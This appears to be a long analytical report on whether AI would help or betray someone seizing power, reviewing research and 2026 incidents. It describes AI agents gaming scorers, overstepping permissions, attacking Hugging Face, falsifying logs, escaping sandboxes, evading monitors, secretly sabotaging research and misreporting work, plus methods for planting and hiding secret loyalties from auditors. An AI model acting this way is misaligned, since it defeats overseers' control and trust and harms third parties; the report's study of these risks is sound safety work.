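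One of them argues that secure power would improve most rulers. He thinks that nearly everyone wishes other people more good than ill, and that rulers have been cruel largely because they were competing for power and feared losing it. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, and he could make everyone's life better while giving up almost nothing. He would also have an adviser that could tell him the truth about anything, and over the years he might become a better person.

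The other writer replied that rulers have usually treated people worse the less they depended on them. King Leopold II, for example, treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horrifically. A ruler with superintelligence would not need anybody's labour, and he could create creatures he liked better than people. An adviser that told him unwelcome truths wouldn't help, because rulers prefer advisers who agree with them. A flattering AI would let him lose touch with other people, who would seem less and less real to him.

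A commenter added that comfort often makes people complacent. A three-year-old who got everything he asked for would not necessarily grow into a wise adult, because he would face the hardships that might teach him something only if he asked for them. An adult with unlimited power might not ask for them either.

Even the optimist saw a 1% to 10% chance of a truly horrible outcome if one of the people most likely to control such an AI did so. That could raise *h* a lot. If that outcome were ten times as bad as an ordinary AI takeover, a 5% chance of it would add 0.5 to *h*, even if all the other possible rulers were kind.

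The whole debate assumes that AI reliably obeys. The argument that rulers would be kind depends most on this assumption, because it relies on their power being secure. If alignment is hard, a ruler's power is not secure. If he suspects that his AI will betray him, or knows that a foreign AI might overpower him, he has the same reasons for suspicion and brutality that dictators have always had. If he wrongly believes he is secure, he may behave well for a time, but he will also trust advice from an AI whose aims differ from his.

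Another commenter described how a ruler could make a half-aligned AI dangerous. The ruler might order the AI to change itself to better protect his position, and the changes might destroy whatever had kept it from harming people. A bad ruler can therefore lower *s* as well as raise *h*.

### What specialists put first

People who study these risks mostly rank AI takeover above human power grabs, but they don't dismiss either. 80,000 Hours calls extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems and gives AI takeover its top rating. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, according to the organization's podcast, and co-wrote the coups report, so the ranking is not independent support for that report's conclusions.

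The ranking covers all the ways AI might develop, so it doesn't show where power grabs would rank if alignment were known to be very hard. But the article lists fear of misalignment as one reason power might stay spread out. Businesses would use less AI if they didn't trust it, and people who wanted power would be less willing to attempt a takeover with it.

The article also considers the critic's question of whether concentrated power could reduce other dangers. A single AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, but people competing to become that developer might take much bigger risks because losing would mean losing everything. 80,000 Hours is unsure which effect is larger. It advises most people to keep power concentration in mind but not to work on it directly, partly because clumsy efforts could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power or start a scramble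 for it.

Numerical estimates are harder to compare than rankings because they cover different events. Davidson guesses that an AI-enabled coup in the United States and an AI takeover each have about a 10% chance, and these guesses already reflect his doubts about alignment. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, one participant gave about 40% to a group of outcomes including gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. They gave about 10% to scheming AI taking over directly, assuming that developers take precautions against it. The 40% isn't an estimate of human power grabs because it covers both futures in which a few people rule and futures in which no human does.

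Kokotajlo is more worried about AI takeover than Davidson is. Rodriguez interviewed him in July 2026 for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo ranked loss of control first and concentration of power second among the five problems with superintelligence that concern him most, ahead of world war, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists or other weak groups. He thought AI systems would more likely than not turn on people "under current conditions", by which he meant a race at full speed.

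He ranks concentration of power second even though he doubts that anyone will be in control. Some of his examples don't require superintelligence, such as a company whose chatbot subtly influences how millions of people vote. His most extreme example does depend on control. In a later interview, reported by Burg and Jekielek for *The Epoch Times*, he said that even if AI companies somehow stayed in control of superintelligence, a tiny group would hold more concentrated power than anyone in history.

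*Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that he puts the chance of catastrophes such as human extinction at about 70% if the world continues on its present course. That figure is second-hand and covers more than AI takeover, but it can stand in for *a*, the chance of AI takeover after somebody stops a coup. With *h* at 0.1, stopping the coup would do harm only if there were more than a 33% chance that the AI would leave the plotter in power for good. If coups don't make AI takeover less likely, that chance is at most 30%. So even at this level of pessimism, the critic has to show that a dictator would make AI takeover less likely.

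The United States and China could also end the race by agreement. Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose Plan A, in which the two countries agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan would still carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If *a* were 0.15, stopping a coup would do harm only if the plotter had more than a 94% chance of staying in power permanently. But he and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

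## What experiments on models show

Researchers have tested parts of the argument on existing language models, though they can't run a coup as an experiment. Some have hidden a loyalty in a model and checked whether auditors could find it. Others have trained a model to do one bad thing and looked for changes in its other behavior. Researchers have also asked ordinary models to help people take power. The results matter for President Marlow's prospects because he needs AI that will help him, keep his secrets and hide nothing from him.

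### Finding a hidden loyalty

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, and found that safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's hidden goal without being told what it was. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the goal.

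One model and four teams make a small sample, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models to examine. In the main experiment, each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of fourteen hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were fairly harmless, such as constant flattery. One was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour.

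The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. When it could only talk to the model, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second AI write a wide range of prompts for the model, raised this to 58%. Tools that read a model's internal activity did less well. The investigator sometimes misread the evidence it had. One model grew steadily more excitable during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery even when it had summaries describing the growing enthusiasm.

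Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The success rate averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group a future system will resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely, so their results may overstate how well the tools would detect scheming.

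These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier example of an executive who thinks there is a 5% chance that his AI is scheming. If his test detects a scheming system 58% of the time and never flags an honest one, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. If it detects a scheming system only 22.2% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 4%. A company could do better by repeating the test and adding human experts, but it would be looking for scheming that nobody had planted, perhaps in a system more capable than the investigator.

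### A loyalty to one politician

The secret loyalty in AuditBench was to a country. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* studied one closer to what a plotter would want, a loyalty to a particular politician. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5 in three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) on new examples. When a user voiced extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

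In models of every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the 200 test conversations meant to trigger it, and almost never in conversations about a different politician. The researchers then audited the models by talking to them and using similar methods, without examining their internals. These audits found nothing when the auditor knew only that secret loyalties exist, or even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger this one. Once the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the best method exposed the loyalty in 17% of responses from one model, while other methods still found nothing.

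That last result is more hopeful than it looks. In the same tests, ordinary versions of the models produced no confirmed sign of a loyalty, so even one confirmed admission in thirty responses would be a strong reason to investigate. Auditors who suspect a loyalty to the president or the head of an AI company can ask about those people by name, but they have no similar list of possibilities to check if an AI has developed a goal of its own. Auditors may therefore detect an AI's secret loyalty to a plotter more easily than the plotter can detect a goal the AI is hiding from him.

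Overly pointed questions can make an ordinary model look loyal, because extreme questions sometimes get extreme answers even from a model with no loyalty. In one set of 20 conversations, an automated auditor given full details of the loyalty got loyal-looking answers from the smallest ordinary model 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the loyal version.

Reading the training data worked better. A separate AI rated 100 samples from each set of training data for how worrying they were. In the set where one example in eight served the hidden loyalty, seven samples got the worst rating, and five of those served the loyalty. Where only one example in 32 did, three samples got the worst rating, and one of those served the loyalty. These numbers are small, but a single suspicious example can be enough to start an investigation. The researchers warn that a more sophisticated attack might not show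 up in the data. An executive who installs a loyalty may also be able to decide who reads the data.

The experiment also gives some idea of how useful such a loyalty would be to its beneficiary. The loyalty failed to appear in three out of ten conversations designed to bring it out. One version, which the researchers trained without examples of when not to be loyal, also favoured the wrong politician in 19 of 100 tests, usually one with similar politics to the right one. The researchers think the true figure was nearer 13, because the AI that judged these tests was too quick to see loyalty. Someone seeking power would not want an AI that confused him with his allies, but fuller training almost eliminated this mistake.

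An unreliable loyalty might still be enough if, as Davidson thought, a coup needs only a tenth of the army's AI systems. Systems that acted for the wrong person would be a bigger problem for whoever was attempting the coup than systems that sometimes failed to act.

In Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a loyalty can be narrow or broad both in the situations that activate it and in what the AI may do once it is active. The Qwen models' loyalties were narrow in both respects, which leaves these models far from the AI in a coup. Dr Reeves's systems, for example, would have had to recognise any opportunity to help him and decide for themselves how to act. The agenda lists building models across that whole range as future research.

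*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one leading model already in public use systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This hints at similar behavior outside the laboratory, but it is an observation rather than an experiment, and consulting someone's views is much less serious than helping him seize a country.

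### When a narrow lesson in harm spreads

Someone who trains an AI to serve an illegitimate end may change its behavior more than they intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the original rate of misaligned answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered ones. The lower figure is probably the better measure of how far the misalignment spread, because the researchers picked the eight questions.

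Other training data can have a stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. One explanation is that the training data serves as evidence about what kind of author the model should imitate, so competent but harmful examples lead it to act as a harmful character in every context. Another is that the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

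*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these accounts on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that existed before the bad training and seemed to represent a persona. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without the bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This favours the first account, at least for that model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still treats the question as open.

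If the first account is right, a plotter who trains an AI to help with a coup may make his own alignment problem worse. The AI may also learn to behave like the sort of person who helps with coups, and such people sometimes lie to their leaders or want to replace them. Marlow's AI, for example, might cancel the handover as he asked and then mislead him about how the army reacted.

The experiments support this only indirectly. None of them trained an AI to carry out a coup and then measured whether it betrayed the person it was working for. A misaligned answer is much less serious than a betrayal, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the measured rates change substantially with the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Either would be a problem for a ruler, but an incompetent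 AI would be less likely to overthrow him.

The purpose that the training implies also seems to matter. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a computer security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This suggests that a president who trained military robots to obey him as commander-in-chief might avoid broad misalignment without trying to, because nothing in the examples might look villainous. An executive who trains an AI to deceive the government for him would find it harder to give the training an innocent purpose.

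The models loyal to one politician are another reason for caution. Training taught them to encourage political violence, yet their answers in ordinary conversations hardly changed. The researchers had added training to keep those answers the same, and someone plotting a power grab would presumably do the same. But the researchers measured how closely the answers matched the original model's, which is weak evidence about how a powerful AI would treat the politician it was supposed to serve.

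It is also unclear how easily developers could remove the side effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They looked for training schedules that would teach a model the narrow task equally well while keeping it better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. In the Qwen model, suppressing the persona pattern worked far better.

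Correcting one symptom of misalignment can leave others. In the financial experiment, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. Its honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, which was higher than before the bad training. But it still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. A ruler who checked only whether his AI told him the truth could miss other misalignment.

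Emergent misalignment might also deter some plotters, because alarming answers to ordinary questions are hard to miss. But a plotter in a hurry might just train the model to stop giving those answers.

### Asking models to help with a power grab

A plotter could avoid this trouble if ordinary models would comply with his requests. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Andrew Hall, March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of historical authoritarian regimes. The scenarios included requests to build mass surveillance systems, spread disinformation and hide an AI model's safety problems from inspectors.

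When Hall asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. The models generally resisted less as the requests became less explicit, and all five complied almost every time with the least explicit version. AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings.

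The gap between models matters because a plotter needs only one that will help, unless his plan depends on having the most capable AI.

Anthropic has since built its own measure based on Hall's work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety report published with the model in May, calls the measure "undermining liberal democracy". It covers election tampering, political surveillance and planning a coup, including one by a leader already in office. The measure was part of an audit of about 2,600 sessions in which other AI models tried to draw out many kinds of bad behaviour.

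Hall reported in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Opus 4.8 had improved on his test. Anthropic found that the model was much less open to misuse in general than comparable earlier models, but that it still occasionally helped with extreme requests, including some for biological and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports less cooperation with misuse in general than in any other model the company tested.

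These are a company's tests of its own products, with its own models as investigators. Hall also wrote that Anthropic was using his scenarios for training as well as evaluation, though the system card says only that his work inspired the measure. If he is right, good scores may partly reflect that training. He wants future scenarios to stay secret so that models cannot be trained on them.

Few independent tests exist so far, and they provide little evidence about coups. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapted Hall's scenarios into 96 requests for ten models, but only twelve of the requests concern a military coup.

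The largest independent test covers much milder behaviour. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models, half American and half Chinese, 576 requests for help with shifting power and 192 others for comparison. The requests ranged from workplace rivalries to matters of government, and none specified an illegal method. The models refused 3.1% of requests that would increase the user's power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of those that would reduce someone else's power without increasing the user's, and 23.6% of those that would take power from someone else and give it to the user.

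The models seemed to distinguish an ambitious colleague from an ambitious ruler, refusing 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take power from a society. They also refused powerful users slightly more often than newcomers, though the difference appeared only when Martorell and colleagues combined all the power-shifting requests. The models still gave at least some help with most requests to take power from a society. This doesn't measure how often they would help with a coup, since a request that names no illegal method may have a lawful answer. A single AI judge graded the responses and agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample of 60.

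The models answered each request once, with extended reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching it on reduced refusals on average. The test therefore can't show what a persistent user could get from a model using extended reasoning.

PowerBench also compared how models respond to human users and AI agents. When the user claimed to be an AI, the odds that a model would refuse to help it take power from someone roughly doubled, though the difference was smaller when a whole society would lose power. If future systems behave the same way, a misaligned AI that needed help from other AI systems would be more likely to get it if a human made the requests, which would give it another reason to keep a human figurehead.

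### When the person asking controls the model

AI developers are better placed than ordinary users to seize power with AI, but few tests use requests that seem to come from a model's own developer. Some of Hall's scenarios come closest. In these, Gemini agreed to build a system that would give executives honest answers and everyone else manipulated ones. A version of GPT-5.4 wrote guidelines that gave less weight to sources critical of OpenAI, though it warned that this might be viewpoint discrimination.

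Hall points out that his test cannot show what someone inside a government or an AI company could get with special access. Such a person might not have to persuade the public version of a model. Anthropic describes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which exist during training and have no safeguards, and it used one as an investigator in its audit of Opus 4.8. Companies have good reasons to keep such versions, but an executive who could use one freely would meet far fewer refusals. Hall concludes that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. If he is right, refusals mainly stop outsiders, not the insiders Davidson and colleagues worry about most.

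Refusals can even help someone who has already taken power. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, including rules imposed by an illegitimate authority. If Marlow issued a decree after cancelling the handover, an AI might refuse to help citizens evade it but help his officials enforce it.

A model that agrees to a task may still not do it properly. Anthropic's alignment science blog describes simulated work at an AI company in which some models interfered with research they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly spoiled an experiment, let it appear to succeed and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models interfered without permission but disclosed it. These individual cases don't show how often this happens. But an AI that objected to a coup might treat its orders the same way,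 which would be good for the public but dangerous for the plotter. Such behavior would also worry honest developers, because they too need to know that an AI has done the work it reports.

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which weakens all of these results, because a model may behave better in a test than it would in a real power grab. Reassuring results are weakened most, because a refusal in an obvious test of authoritarian behaviour may show only that the model can identify the response testers want. Helping in such a test still shows that the model is willing to help.

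### Whether the AI would hand power back

No laboratory study can yet show whether a superhuman system would give power back to the person who ordered it to seize a country. Researchers could put a current model in charge of a simulated government and ask it to step down. A refusal would be worrying, but they would learn much less if it agreed, because any of the three versions of Steward might step down when no real power was at stake.

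Using stronger models might not make the experiment more informative. A more capable system would probably be better at noticing that the government was simulated, and researchers could not safely give it a real one. Researchers can measure how often auditors find planted goals, and whether that rate falls as models become more capable than the auditors. But the chance that an AI would leave a plotter in power (*s* in the earlier formula) depends on what it would do once nobody could overrule it, and no test has put a model in that position.

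## What the conduct of AI systems and developers in 2026 shows

In 2026 several AI systems took serious actions that nobody had asked for, and their developers had to decide whether to keep using the systems. Someone trying to seize power would face a similar decision if he saw signs of misalignment in his AI. These events therefore give some evidence about whether misaligned AI stays useful enough to rely on, and whether people stop relying on it once they see it misbehave.

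The evidence is indirect, since none of these events shows anyone using AI to seize a state. Most of the misbehaviour happened while developers were testing or training their models, and much of what the public knows about it comes from the companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and over the next five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that OpenAI invited to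 investigate.

Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They could not pass honestly, so they tried to trick the program that scored them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The attack was probably unnecessary. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

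These agents behaved much like the version of Steward that only wants good ratings. That version seemed fairly harmless, but in July hundreds of agents attacked another organisation's systems, apparently just for the prospect of a passing mark. METR also found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, so they had not simply misunderstood their instructions. A coup would probably involve quite a few orders that such a system cannot carry out honestly, and Marlow should be careful about giving it those orders.

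The agents also cooperated more than Redwood Research's account of fitness-seekers might suggest. They had different tasks but worked together on a problem they shared. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active. Others joined experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the group. Some of them may have been sacrificing little, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Still, a ruler who hopes that copies of his AI will inform on one another has less reason for confidence than before July.

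He also could not fully trust the agents' records. The agents researched ways to alter the logs of their own actions, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale.

METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

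OpenAI agrees with its investigators on the main point. It describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally and ran with reduced safeguards. There have been other cases of this kind. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents. In some, the agents went against what their users wanted, and in others they escaped from a test or made up results.

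### Useful despite their faults

OpenAI's customers kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test. On 3 September, OpenAI launched a stronger model, Astra. *GPT-6 Astra* reported how both models did on a new test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. Without the safeguards used in the public version, Sol did so 48% of the time. The announcement also compared Astra's speed with Sol's in OpenAI's programming tool, where people were still using Sol.

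So a model that exceeded its authority in almost half of these cases was still useful enough to sell. This supports the view that people will rely on misaligned AI, although customers had safeguards around the model and mostly gave it ordinary tasks, few of which would have been impossible.

Astra never exceeded its authority on OpenAI's test, and the company called it "our most aligned model". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, got the opposite ranking when it compared Astra with another model, Sol. It gave the models simulated cybersecurity work and counted how often they completed an unauthorised attack through software that others depended on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. In some runs, Astra went ahead even though its instructions stated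 that anything not listed was out of bounds.

The two tests set different tasks, and the institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation. But someone who saw only OpenAI's result might have concluded that the problem was gone. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Likewise, an executive's AI could pass his tests before a coup and still be unreliable during it.

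The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

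Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up on them early. Jain said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. If that is generally true, it is a problem for anyone plotting to seize power. He needs an AI that keeps going when soldiers or officials get in its way, but a more persistent AI may be less likely to ask him before doing something he would have forbidden.

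Anthropic's figures are more encouraging. It tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

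The drop from 39% to 3.1% may mean that Anthropic got better at alignment. But Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A president's advisers could not easily tell from such a drop whether the model had become more obedient or better at recognising tests.

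### Pauses that lasted days or weeks

Fear of misalignment did restrain OpenAI after July, though not at the first signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had already communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. On 20 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

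OpenAI then slowed down, giving up development time and computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many research jobs involving Astra until it could move them to safer systems. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

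In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop whenever it finds a safety risk unacceptable, and presents the summer pause as an example of keeping that promise.

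Another incident followed within weeks, on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes and that they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert came quickly, at least compared with July, when agents had worked together for days. The response was slower, although OpenAI had written in August that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

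OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, along with any other use of them that involved tools. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. It found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their actions from its monitors.

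Outside researchers at METR and Redwood, who had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, also reported in October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but the researchers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

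The shelved release is the best evidence that fear of misalignment can restrain a developer. OpenAI had set a launch date for GPT-6.1 Astra but scrapped the release because the model went beyond its instructions and misreported its work. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's planned initial public offering.

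OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite some faults it had found itself. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But when reporting on its work, GPT-6.2 more often failed to mention obstacles it had met, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Problems with honest reporting had been one reason for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI evidently judged that GPT-6.2's remaining faults were small enough to accept, and said it was investigating why the model left things out.

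Together, these decisions support the view that developers will keep deploying models despite visible misalignment. Such misalignment delayed OpenAI by days or weeks and prevented one release, but never led it to abandon a line of models. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down, but both companies had released stronger models by mid-November.

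Plotters might be more cautious than OpenAI, however, because they would lack many of the safeguards that made it willing to continue. OpenAI cut its models off from the internet, added monitoring and repaired the systems that contained them. These measures let a company use an AI that it doesn't fully trust. Marlow can't do much of this, because Steward has to reach the army's networks and direct its machines, and most of the people who might monitor it would object to what it was doing. He also couldn't invite METR in to look for weaknesses. The companies' example therefore shows that people will use AI whose alignment they doubt when they can contain it, which is weaker evidence about someone who has to use it without containment.

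A plotter would also have more to lose from a pause than OpenAI, which could stop for 11 days and still have a product to sell afterwards. A plotter whose term ends in January might not have another chance.

### Who can use the strongest models

Davidson and colleagues warned that exclusive access could help a small group seize power. In 2026 developers did restrict access to their strongest models, but mostly in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, to a model that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get this rating. Ordinary subscribers could use Astra within days of its launch, but OpenAI kept the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers,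 according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-6.2 refuse more high-risk requests, and that it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. It also reports that no model tested could break into a fully protected target or solve any of the 15 hardest challenges. So the few people with full access did not yet have an AI that could hack any target, let alone overpower a state.

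On 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from the public, citing national security, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Two weeks later it partly relented and allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

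By November, organisations could apply to Anthropic to use Mythos 5.2 for security or biology, and business customers could use it through a product that scans code for flaws. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams in the US public sector.

An earlier trial shows how useful such access is. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), an article from a Hong Kong technology site, reports that some of the participating organisations found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. One of them, the consulting firm Booz Allen, claimed that a single analyst had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, which used to take a larger team several months. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic did not publish how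 serious they were or how many had been fixed. But if the Booz Allen figure is roughly right, one person with this model could already do work that used to require the knowledge and consent of many, at least in this field.

A president, unlike a company head, does not control the best AI by default, but the June order showed that the administration could make a company withdraw a model and then decide who could have it back. The administration used this power to limit access, and nothing in these reports suggests that it tried to keep the model for itself.

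The largest gap in access may be between developers and everyone else. The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was never released to the public. Jain said OpenAI's standards are particularly high for models it releases to users, which suggests that employees may work with models that don't meet them. Fear of misalignment could then make access more exclusive, because a company that withholds a model as not safe enough for the public still has access to it.

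AI has begun to take over some of the research at AI companies, which Davidson and colleagues thought might narrow access to a few executives. Anthropic said in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI's agents were less independent on difficult work. Of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security. An executive who wanted to install a secret loyalty would therefore still have had many human researchers around him who might notice, though that may change soon if Claude's share keeps growing at a similar rate.

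### A supplier that set limits for the army

The US military and Anthropic spent much of the year arguing about who decides what an AI may refuse to do. Anthropic wanted its contracts to keep certain limits on the government's use of its models. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

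Anthropic challenged both decisions in court and won one case. In August a federal judge in California called the designation under the first law "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

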